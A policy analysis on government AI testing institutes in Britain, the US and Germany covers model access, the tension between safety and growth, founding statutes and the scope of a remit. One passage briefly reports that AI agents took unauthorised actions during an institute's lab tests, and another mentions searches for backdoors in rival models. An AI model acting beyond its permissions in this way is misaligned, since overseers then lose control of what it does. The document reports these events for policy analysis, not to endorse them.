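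| UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 after the reported US reversal | Does not explain the timing | Does not explain the timing | Does not fit | Fits |
| OpenAI opened its systems to four private evaluators | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear |

UK AISI's competence explains well why a developer might want its help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-deployment tests, which is free advice for a company about to release a product. But competence cannot explain why, in September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations and not to UK AISI. The institute did not become less skilled between August and the model's launch, and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that it has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

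Loss of trust in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems an unlikely reason for Anthropic's decision to exclude every organisation outside the United States, although it is more plausible at first sight. In August, AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions during tests in its lab. On 1 October the institute described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. The incident might have made a developer hesitate to send its next model there. But OpenAI, whose agents were also involved, still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra, and excluding every non-US organisation would be an odd response to a problem at one British lab.

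Britain has the best-known record of access to unreleased models, although it has no legal power to make developers share them. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, replied to the Mythos 5.1 story that an institute like Britain's "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might have helped in September, but only partly, because Parliament can control what companies sell in Britain much more easily than it can make them send models there. If Britain banned the sale of untested models and Washington asked a developer to keep a model from British testers, the developer could delay its British launch.

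The home-government explanation best fits the whole sequence from June to November. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected something similar. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of foreign institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than another two years "unserious". The return of access in the autumn counts against his forecast, but two months of renewed testing is too short a period to refute it.

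GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because UK AISI tested it during the same period that the institute was denied Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra first and then had no objection to sharing it, which would fit what the unnamed official said about policy. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than OpenAI. There isn't enough public information to tell which explanation is right.

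American policy also cannot explain why Britain had Mythos Preview in April and Germany did not, since both are foreign allies. Most likely, the home government limits what a developer may share abroad, and within those limits the developer chooses testers it considers useful and safe.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave a further sign that competence and trust matter within these limits by agreeing to give four private evaluators "deep access" to its systems. This may include source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will see some unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo among the organisations that grew up around UK AISI, so being part of the British scene evidently does not disqualify a tester. None of the four can fine OpenAI or forbid a release. But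 the agreements were not purely a reward for good testing, because OpenAI made them under political pressure and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety.

### Does it have to be a dedicated institute?

None of these events isolates the effect of having a dedicated, non-regulatory institute. UK AISI differs from Germany's agencies in budget, experience and legal powers. A fair test would need two equally skilled bodies in the same country, one with regulatory powers and one without, requesting access to the same model.

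The experience of ENISA, an existing cybersecurity agency, is the closest thing to a test of whether access requires a dedicated institute. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, so developers will deal with such agencies. But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then, so ENISA was testing an older version, whereas UK AISI had seen Mythos before its release. A specialist team with an existing relationship seems to get access faster, which matters a great deal when a model will be on sale in a few weeks.

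ENISA's case is less informative about the "non-regulatory" part, because the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. It therefore remains reasonable to argue that fear of regulators might influence developers, but there is no case from 2026 in which a developer clearly acted on that fear, although Germany may provide one.

### The German difficulty

Developers have some reason to be wary of the BNetzA's part in AISI Deutschland. If a developer lends the institute an unreleased model and the testers find that a safeguard fails, a BNetzA employee on the team would know about it. If the BNetzA is investigating a product built on that model, it might then ask the European Commission to act, and the developer would have helped start a case against itself by volunteering for the test.

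The legal risk this creates for the developer is small. As Pralle and colleagues explain, the BNetzA can make such a request only where it is necessary and proportionate to help with its market surveillance tasks. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models, so a German request would alert it to a problem without giving it a new power. But testing is voluntary, and even a small legal risk may lead a company's lawyers to advise waiting until after the release. Germany would then lose the early access it wanted.

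Uncertainty about the institute's future makes this worse. Pralle and colleagues point out that developers need to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or with a body that may later take on regulatory tasks. The BSI has said expressly that the institute is non-regulatory, which should help, but that statement alone does not determine what a BNetzA employee may do with information learned at the institute.

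The remedy Pralle and colleagues suggest is to pass on only general findings and keep the rest inside the institute. For practical reasons, this would probably not be enough in Germany.

The present institute is hardly separate from the BSI and the BNetzA. Its specialists still work for those agencies, so the rule would have to separate them from their own colleagues and managers. A ban on forwarding documents would not stop an investigator from using what she remembered from a recent test. The specialists would need to work only for the institute for a fixed period, then wait for a further period before handling a case involving the same developer. A small pool of specialists may not have enough people for this.

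General findings can also identify a developer. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If a German institute had told the BNetzA then that "a current model" could do this, the regulator would have known which one. Withholding the name protects a developer better once several companies have models with the same ability, but by then the warning is less urgent.

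The rule would still allow much of the useful work. After UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to take old ones offline. The BSI could give German companies similar advice based on a general finding. It would need the details only to deal with a flaw in a particular model, and Germany could define an exception for such cases in advance. For example, the institute could give the developer a deadline for fixing the flaw, and pass the details to the BSI only if the developer missed it.

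A law forbidding the agencies to use voluntary disclosures in enforcement would convince a developer more than a promise by two ministries. The law would also have to say whether the agencies may act on a disclosed flaw that they also discover independently. Otherwise, a company could protect itself from an investigation by disclosing everything to the institute first. Germany could reduce the problem further by giving the testers a different employer. Neither measure would help if the White House asked American companies not to share a model abroad.

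### Relying on partners' findings

A government without direct access can still learn from governments that have it. In February 2025 a British minister told MPs that the institute's research would be shared with allies, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Britain has since made an agreement with Australia's institute, and it shares good testing practice through the international network, according to the UK government. Methods are easiest to share because they need not reveal anything about a company's unreleased product.

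Britain's access agreements protect developers' trade secrets, so UK AISI probably cannot share everything it learns with a partner. Its published results may also come late. The institute published its GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale. The British prime minister had received them before a speech the previous day, but a German official who relied on the institute's website would have had to wait for publication.

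Partners can also test a model together. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Germany could not have contributed much without a team that already knew how to do such testing. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government with enough computing power can test the model without the developer's permission.

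Another weakness of relying on Britain is that Germany would lose its indirect source of information if Britain lost direct access. In September, UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, so it had no findings of its own about the model to share with Berlin. A German institute with its own agreements might not have done better, since Anthropic excluded all organisations outside the United States. To be less exposed, Germany would need contacts in Washington as well as London. It could also ask the EU agency ENISA about the models it has tested.

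Germany had no counterpart body before August 2026. Its clearest loss was the chance to ask its own questions, for instance about the German financial system. It also had no established testing team to propose to Anthropic in April. But it saved the cost of an institute, and the security advice that Britain published was as useful in Germany as in Britain. The loss is hard to measure because there is no public evidence that earlier access would have prevented a particular attack on Germany.

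Opening AISI Deutschland did not quickly fill the gap, since the BSI had still not tested Mythos by late October. The new body can still test released models without special treatment. Organisations working on cyber defence can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and anyone can use Fable 5.2 with its safeguards. If German testers found problems in these models that Anthropic had missed, the company would have a good reason to give them earlier access to the next one.

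## Keeping safety a priority beside growth policy

A minister who wants an AI company to invest in the country may not welcome a test showing that the company's newest model is dangerous. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) could have faced this conflict at any time from 2023 to 2026, because it both housed UK AISI and promoted AI. Supporters of a separate institute fear that such a ministry will put growth ahead of safety, and they expect a separate body to cope better with a change of government. Economic theory and the history of nuclear power and offshore drilling offer some support for the fear. The evidence on changes of government is less clear, since the British and American institutes both survived them but neither kept its original purpose intact.

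### How one task crowds out another

In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why an employee may neglect some tasks when the employer can measure others much better. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on what the test covers and less on creative thinking, even if the school wants both.

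A minister can count investments and open a data centre, but successful safety work often leaves nothing to show because the attack it prevented never happened. A prime minister who cares about both may therefore reward growth more than safety.

This can leave safety with no effort at all, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ministry divides its effort between growth and safety, and a total effort of e places a burden of e²/2 on it. The burden is 0.5 for one unit of effort, 2 for two and 4.5 for three, so each additional unit is harder than the last. The prime minister rewards growth at 3 per unit of effort and safety at 1. Since the burden is the same for either task, the ministry puts all its effort into growth and stops at 3 units, where the added burden of a little more effort equals the added reward.

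Now suppose the government sets up a second body that works only on safety. The ministry still produces 3 units of growth. The new body earns nothing from growth, so it works on safety until a little more effort would cost more than the reward of 1, which happens at 1 unit. The country gets that unit of safety but pays 0.5 for the extra effort, plus the cost of a second body's managers, offices and computers. The second body is worthwhile if the public values the unit of safety at more than these combined costs.

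Supporters of integration reply that the prime minister could either reward safety as highly as growth or lower the reward for growth. If safety also earned 3 per unit, the ministry would be as willing to produce 2 units of growth and 1 of safety as 3 of growth, and would do so if asked. But the prime minister would then need to recognise good safety work. Counting the models tested, for example, would encourage the ministry to run many easy tests. Lowering the reward for growth to 1 instead would cut the ministry's total effort from 3 units to 1.

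The other reply is that the two tasks may help each other. Let g be growth and s be safety, and suppose doing both costs g²/2 + s²/2 − gs/2. The last term is the saving from doing them together, perhaps because the same experts can work on both. With the original rewards of 3 and 1, a single ministry would then produce about 4.7 units of growth and 3.3 of safety, more of each than two separate bodies would produce without the saving.

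| Arrangement | Reward for growth | Reward for safety | Growth produced | Safety produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ministry, tasks compete for effort | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two bodies with one task each | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One ministry, equal rewards | 3 | 3 | 2, if asked | 1, if asked |
| One ministry, each task makes the other easier | 3 | 1 | About 4.7 | About 3.3 |

The British government believes that safety helps growth. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government also said in October that AI's economic benefits depended on protecting infrastructure, public services and businesses against AI-enabled threats.

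Much security work plausibly helps adoption. A bank is more likely to use a model if somebody has checked that criminals cannot easily turn it against the bank. Safety work is less likely to help adoption when a test might delay a popular product or annoy a company that is about to build a data centre. A ministry responsible for both safety and growth will therefore tend to do the safety work that helps people adopt AI and neglect the work that might slow adoption.

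A separate institute can stop a growth ministry from taking its staff for other work, but it still depends on a government that cares about the results. In the model's illustration, the safety body produces 1 unit because the prime minister rewards safety at 1. Under a successor who rewarded it at 0.2, it would produce 0.2 units.

UK AISI was already partly separate when it belonged to DSIT. Its researchers worked only on evaluation and safety, so the ministry's growth plans did not directly take up their time, but the institute still competed with those plans for money and the technology secretary's attention.

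### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

Governments have split promotion from oversight in other fields, mostly after an accident or a loss of public trust. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. That year, Congress found that separating the two roles was in the public interest and passed the Energy Reorganization Act. The act abolished the commission, giving licensing and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

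Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Congress had separated promotion from regulation, but many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission and kept its habits.

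The Minerals Management Service, an agency in the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

The national commission that investigated the spill reported in January 2011 that the agency's interest in revenue had conflicted with its duty to ensure safety. But it found that inspectors had also lacked the money and technical expertise to keep up with drilling in ever deeper water, shortages that a reorganisation could not fix. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that restructuring had not solved long-standing problems at the new safety bureau, which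 was still using investigation policies from before the disaster.

Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, an independent commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. A law of June 2012 created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September under the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The law also restricts transfers of the authority's staff back to offices that promote nuclear power, so that they have less reason to please a future employer.

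In November 2024 Japan's new nuclear authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the authority's first such refusal under the rules introduced after Fukushima. The refusal is a better sign of independence than the new organisation chart, and the parliamentary commission had warned that changing the names of institutions would not solve the problem.

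These cases support separating promotion from oversight, but they show that separation is not enough without money, expertise and a change of habits. The benefit may also be smaller than they suggest, because agencies that did both jobs for decades without trouble don't prompt inquiries.

Regulators are also an imperfect comparison for an institute that only tests. A nuclear regulator can close a plant, which gives a ministry that wants the plant open a strong reason to interfere. UK AISI cannot stop a release, so a minister responsible for growth has less to gain from influencing it. But it needs developers to give it access to their models, so it might be tempted to please them whichever ministry hosted it.

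Improper influence would also be harder to detect at a testing institute than at a nuclear inspectorate. Nuclear inspectors work from written standards, so outsiders can sometimes tell when they ignore one. UK AISI chooses many of its own research questions and publishes only some of its results. If a minister discouraged a line of research, an inquiry might find no record of it.

### Britain's new name and narrower focus in 2025

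On 14 February 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also get a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

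The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and help the economy. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged it, and the government wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude models could help government agencies, and that Anthropic would continue to work with the institute. The government was seeking Anthropic's help with growth while its institute tested Anthropic's models.

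This created a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that it influenced a test. The institute's findings on Mythos Preview, published more than a year later, are only weak evidence of independence, because they largely agreed with what Anthropic had said about the model. Publishing a result that a developer had wanted to keep private would be stronger evidence.

Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. This was mostly true of the research on weapons and cyber-attacks. But the institute's earlier experiment on career advice was about bias, so Kyle's statement was too strong.

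Kyle (2025) explained the decision further in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. DSIT would deal with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for tools that reduce discrimination and its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI is safe to use). This is a form of integration in which one ministry assigns different risks to different teams. It can work well, but the teams studying bias might not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

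The letter also shows that the institute's job still went beyond stopping criminals and hostile states. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that models themselves might pose risks even without a malicious user, and said that Britain could not ignore those risks. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. The institute therefore lost part of its remit but kept the research on frontier models for which Sunak had created it.

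### The American institute under three names

The American institute was in greater danger. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025 and left the institute out of the American delegation to the Paris AI summit. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the institute narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative. Axios saw the resources given to NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, as a better indicator of the government's priorities than the institute's name.

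On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In a statement quoted by CDO Magazine, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

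CAISI's tasks changed less than Lutnick implied. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and help companies develop voluntary standards. Foreign competition became more prominent, since CAISI was to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in rivals' systems and oppose excessive regulation by foreign governments.

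In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, MacKenzie saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That seems right for the institute's testing work. But unlike an institute whose only task is safety, one that helps its country's companies compete has a reason to examine foreign models more critically than domestic ones.

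By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably stems from Trump's order in late September that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* recounts. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as the industry's main contact for testing, in almost the same words as in 2025.

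Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent director. The government had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. Two unnamed former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

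The centre had also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. It did not stop publishing altogether, since a NIST news page lists guidance, issued under the CAISSI name, on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. Such guidance is useful to developers, but it doesn't give the public the centre's findings on particular models.

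The American institute has survived a president who thinks little of its original purpose. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute most likely survived because it was useful. Companies wanted a single place for testing, the administration wanted to know about Chinese models, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

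### Britain abolishes the host department

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost immediately. Its science and innovation work moved to an enlarged business department, digital government to the culture department, and UK AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

The government said AI was too important to leave to one department. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said the scale of the changes required "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", according to Computer Weekly. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports that Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that science and technology were not an isolated issue. Burnham also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet, which Narayan had not done as a junior minister under Keir Starmer.

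Several people who had helped build Britain's AI policy disagreed. In comments collected by Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026), Hogarth said that reorganisations like this "basically distract departments for a year", and that a government serious about growth would not do it. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, called the plan a big mistake because it would tie up the most senior science and technology officials at a critical time. According to Raconteur, Hogarth also warned that civil servants leave during random reorganisations.

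The comments in *Times Higher Education* come from posts Hogarth and Clifford wrote on X before the government confirmed the plan. Both objected to the break-up of DSIT, and neither said in those posts that the Cabinet Office would be a bad host for the institute. Hogarth had an interest in the matter because he chaired a body in that department, though this role also gave him a good view of the downsides of a reorganisation.

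In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government think tank after the announcement, Dunlop called the change a mistake. DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas Narayan now works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop added that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption caused by its own creation.

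Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, points out that the Institute for Government's own commission had recommended a stronger centre in 2024, with an office combining the prime minister's staff and the core of the Cabinet Office. Burnham could have created that office and put UK AISI in or near it without abolishing DSIT, so the case for giving UK AISI a more powerful host is separate from the case for breaking up DSIT.

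DSIT had weaknesses too. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies and AI hype. If Freeguard is right about the deference, that is a reason to move a testing institute out of a department like DSIT.

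The Cabinet Office was probably a better choice than the business department. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told City AM that science and AI would get little attention in the business department because they would compete with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy. IoD's *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* describes the same risk for technology in any large department with urgent political problems. Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* argues, however, that a large department has more influence in Cabinet, and that science did fairly well in the business department from 2009 to 2023. But that influence helps safety only if the minister chooses to use it that way.

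The move kept safety and growth together. The UK government gave the new AI taskforce the job of unlocking AI's opportunities for growth, prosperity and the public sector, without mentioning safety. The institute's host is therefore still responsible for promoting AI, at least within government. The main change is that the institute is now closer to the prime minister.

That closeness was visible by the end of November. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of parliamentary committees question the prime minister, that UK AISI had written to him about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute also found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.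 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said human control would be central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will also publish proposals for international standards.

Safety had become a higher priority, but the reorganisation may not have been the cause. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer, and the week before the hearing a cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry had forced services offline. Burnham said AI tools had assisted that attack, and he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since July. A prime minister facing these events would probably have wanted to hear from the institute wherever it sat in government.

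The predicted year of distraction has not obviously affected testing. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, six weeks after the announcement. The evidence of disruption is slight. A parliamentary committee waited almost two months for a reply to a meeting request, and the web page for the letter by de Zoete and Burnikell still described the institute as part of DSIT. It is too early to know whether the reorganisation drove good people away.

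### Body, budget and purpose

Surviving a new government can mean that an institute continues to exist, keeps its funding, or keeps doing the work it was founded to do. The British and American cases differed on all three.

| Change | Body | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, new government in 2024 and new name in 2025 | Survived in the same ministry | New multi-year funding in June 2025 | Kept frontier testing, dropped bias, added criminal misuse |
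| United States, new president and new name in 2025 | Survived within NIST | Narrowly avoided major cuts | Kept national security tests, added support for American industry |
| United States, autumn 2026 | Survived under a third name | Still about $10 million a year | Less public reporting, possible White House influence |
| Britain, July 2026 | Moved to the Cabinet Office | Increased in October | No announced cut, new work on international standards |

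All four changes left the body in place, which is encouraging for supporters of dedicated institutes. But this evidence covers only two countries over three years, throughout which interest in AI grew. Nobody yet knows how such an institute would fare under a government that needed to save money and no longer considered AI urgent.

An institute with its own name also attracts attention, which can help or hurt it. Journalists noticed when the American institute came close to losing much of its staff and money. If a government quietly moved 20 AI testers in a cybersecurity agency to other work, the change might never make the news. But a new government may want to change a predecessor's well-known project to make it its own, which is one way to read the British and American renamings. A less prominent team inside an agency might have been left alone.

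### What a founding statute would protect

UK AISI has no founding law, so Burnham could move it without asking Parliament. A statute could require a parliamentary vote before any government abolished the institute. The statute could also define the institute's purpose, give its director a fixed term with limited grounds for dismissal, and require it to regularly publish results that do not endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

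The rule on publication may matter most. Burnham asked UK AISI to publish its letter, which suited his call for international action. A prime minister who disliked a similar warning could withhold it. The American centre's recent silence shows why the decision to publish should not be left entirely to the government.

However, a government could obey the statute and still appoint a weak director when the fixed term ended, or give the institute a budget too small to hire good researchers. Ministers could also ignore the institute's advice.

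A later parliament can also change an agency's legal purpose. The 1974 law that governs the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has protected it well for more than half a century, but in 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said that he had been given no cause. The law made political interference harder and more visible but did not prevent it, even though the agency was designed to be independent.

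One disadvantage of a statute is that it can delay an institute's work on new risks. If Britain had written a detailed list of risks into law in 2023, its institute might have needed an amendment before it could set up a team on criminal misuse. A broad purpose, such as studying serious risks from advanced AI, would avoid this and still make it hard to turn the institute into a promoter of the industry.

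British MPs have proposed a law on AI safety, mainly to add powers that UK AISI lacks. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises a committee report that recommends keeping the institute as a source of technical evidence and creating a separate regulator. This would keep testing separate from enforcement, but Parliament would have to add a further provision to the bill to secure the institute's independence from the Cabinet Office.

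Germany could do this more easily because its institute may need a law anyway. AISI Deutschland rests on a government decision, which another government could reverse. If that happened, the BSI and the BNetzA would remain, but their specialists could return to other duties and the testing would end. If the Bundestag passes the pay exemption that Bitkom wants, it could use the same law to define the institute's purpose, protect its director and require it to publish.

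## The breadth of the remit and the risk of duplication

A law defining AISI Deutschland's purpose would have to specify which risks it studies, and the German government has not settled that. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision of June 2026 seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. Under the August announcement, the institute is also expected to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society and, in its second phase, to cover more subjects. Two German proposals differ widely in scope. Bitkom wants a laboratory for a few extreme dangers, whereas a group of researchers wants an institute that also studies AI in offices, hospitals and police work.

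### Two proposals

Bitkom would limit the institute to research and reporting on frontier models, focused on four threats to Germany's security and sovereignty: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI systems, and mass manipulation. The staff would test models, study safeguards and write regular reports for several ministries. They would try to spot dangerous capabilities early, but others would respond to actual attacks. The institute would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that, according to Bitkom, already handle them competently.

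The researchers call their proposed institute DAISI. CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI at DFKI, names seven authors: Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute and Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg. Wählisch reports that DFKI researchers also want the institute to cover ethics, privacy and human oversight, and the use of AI in workplaces, medicine, policing and public services. Pralle and colleagues describe a broad design by a group of researchers, which they date to October 2025. All three sources are almost certainly describing the same concept.

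Baum wants an umbrella structure so that the institute does not add to fragmentation. CERTAIN says that the concept aims to enable AI rather than slow it down, and that Germany suffers geopolitical and technical consequences from not having an institute.

These are good reasons for coordination, but they do not show that the institute should cover so many subjects. An umbrella structure could cover four threats just as well. A better argument for breadth is that the same general-purpose model can write malware, sort job applications and summarise patient records, so testers can adapt the methods they learned for one use to another.

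Both sides have a stake in how broad the remit is. DFKI and CISPA would probably get more work from a broad institute, and some of Bitkom's members sell AI products that such an institute might criticise.

### Staffing, trust and legitimacy

If the institute had 110 specialists, roughly as many technical staff as UK AISI has, dividing them evenly among Bitkom's four threats would give teams of about 27. Adding the seven subjects on Wählisch's list would reduce each team to 10. An even split is unrealistic, and people who are good at running tests can work on several subjects. But a team of 10 with its own research to do would struggle to set it aside for two weeks whenever a developer offered a new model.

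Even the narrow remit needs cybersecurity experts, biologists and people who can run manipulation experiments with human participants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical review of AI governance, points out that UK AISI's Trends Report documents capabilities beyond its evaluators' expertise. If the best-funded institute has this problem, a new German one should be cautious about taking on more subjects.

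Developers may also be warier of a broad institute, since more of its work would be close to what regulators oversee. Employment and law enforcement are particularly sensitive because the AI Act sets strict rules for many AI systems used there. If testers found that an unreleased model ranked women's job applications lower, a supervisory authority would want to know.

A broad remit need not discourage every frontier developer from giving the institute early access to its models. The diagnostic software used in hospitals, for example, often comes from companies that have no frontier model to share. The institute could also limit its studies of bias to models already on sale, and use voluntary early access only to test for the most dangerous capabilities.

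Public legitimacy is the best argument for the broad remit. Most people are much more likely to have a computer reject their job application than to experience a biological attack, and they may wonder why a publicly funded institute ignores the more likely harm. But legitimacy also depends on who sets the remit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the British institute's legitimacy as "strained" partly because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The Bundestag could avoid much of this criticism by voting on a narrow remit and explaining which issues it excluded and who would handle them.

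### Present harms and thin expertise

Critics of a narrow institute say that it would neglect harms that are already happening. The evidence on cyberattacks only partly supports them. In TÜV-Verband and BSI's *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*, a survey of more than 500 German companies with at least 20 employees, 17 per cent reported an attack or attempted fraud in the previous 12 months in which they knew or suspected that AI had played a part. Only 6 per cent had a confirmed case.

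But 90 per cent of the affected companies reported deceptive emails, which can be written without a frontier model. Practical advice from the BSI will probably help these companies more than a test of the newest model. The survey therefore supports Bitkom's claim that an institute can leave some present harms to others, at least where an agency as active as the BSI is responsible for them.

Bitkom's claim is less convincing when many organisations use the same model. A data protection authority can examine one employer's recruitment software. But if thousands of employers build such software on one general-purpose model, the authorities will see many separate cases, and it may be nobody's job in Germany to test the model itself for a bias that all the software shares. UK AISI's early experiment on career advice found this kind of bias. A narrow German institute could help by lending its test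 methods and computing time to any authority that asked, without needing expertise in employment.

The opposite objection is that a broad institute would master none of its subjects. Supporters can reply that it doesn't have to employ an expert on each one. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), most of the early institutes, particularly the British and American ones, wanted their own researchers but also funded outside work and cooperated with companies, universities and civil society. A German institute could have doctors choose the questions for a test of medical advice and then run the test itself.

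Using outside experts works well for a study that takes a year, but less well for a test before release, because the experts would have to be available immediately and the developer would have to agree to let them see the model. Germany would therefore do best to start with a few extreme risks in-house and deal with other subjects through partners.

A remit limited to extreme risks can still cover too few models. Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute should not confine itself to general-purpose models with systemic risk under the AI Act. For example, genome language models, which work with genetic sequences, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they warn that too wide a definition of frontier AI could overextend the institute. Defining the remit by the harm a model could do would let the testers examine a risky genome model without following every specialised model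 on the market.

### Who already does what

Several German bodies already do parts of the work proposed for the institute. The table shows where the institute would add something and where it would mostly repeat existing work.

| Task | Who already does it | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | The BSI | Overlap if the institute builds defences or advises companies on everyday attacks |
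| Product safety | Sector authorities and testing organisations | Gap in fields without an experienced authority, but a supervisor has to fill it |
| AI Act supervision | The BNetzA and sector authorities, with the AI Office for general-purpose models | Little overlap while the institute has no regulatory powers |
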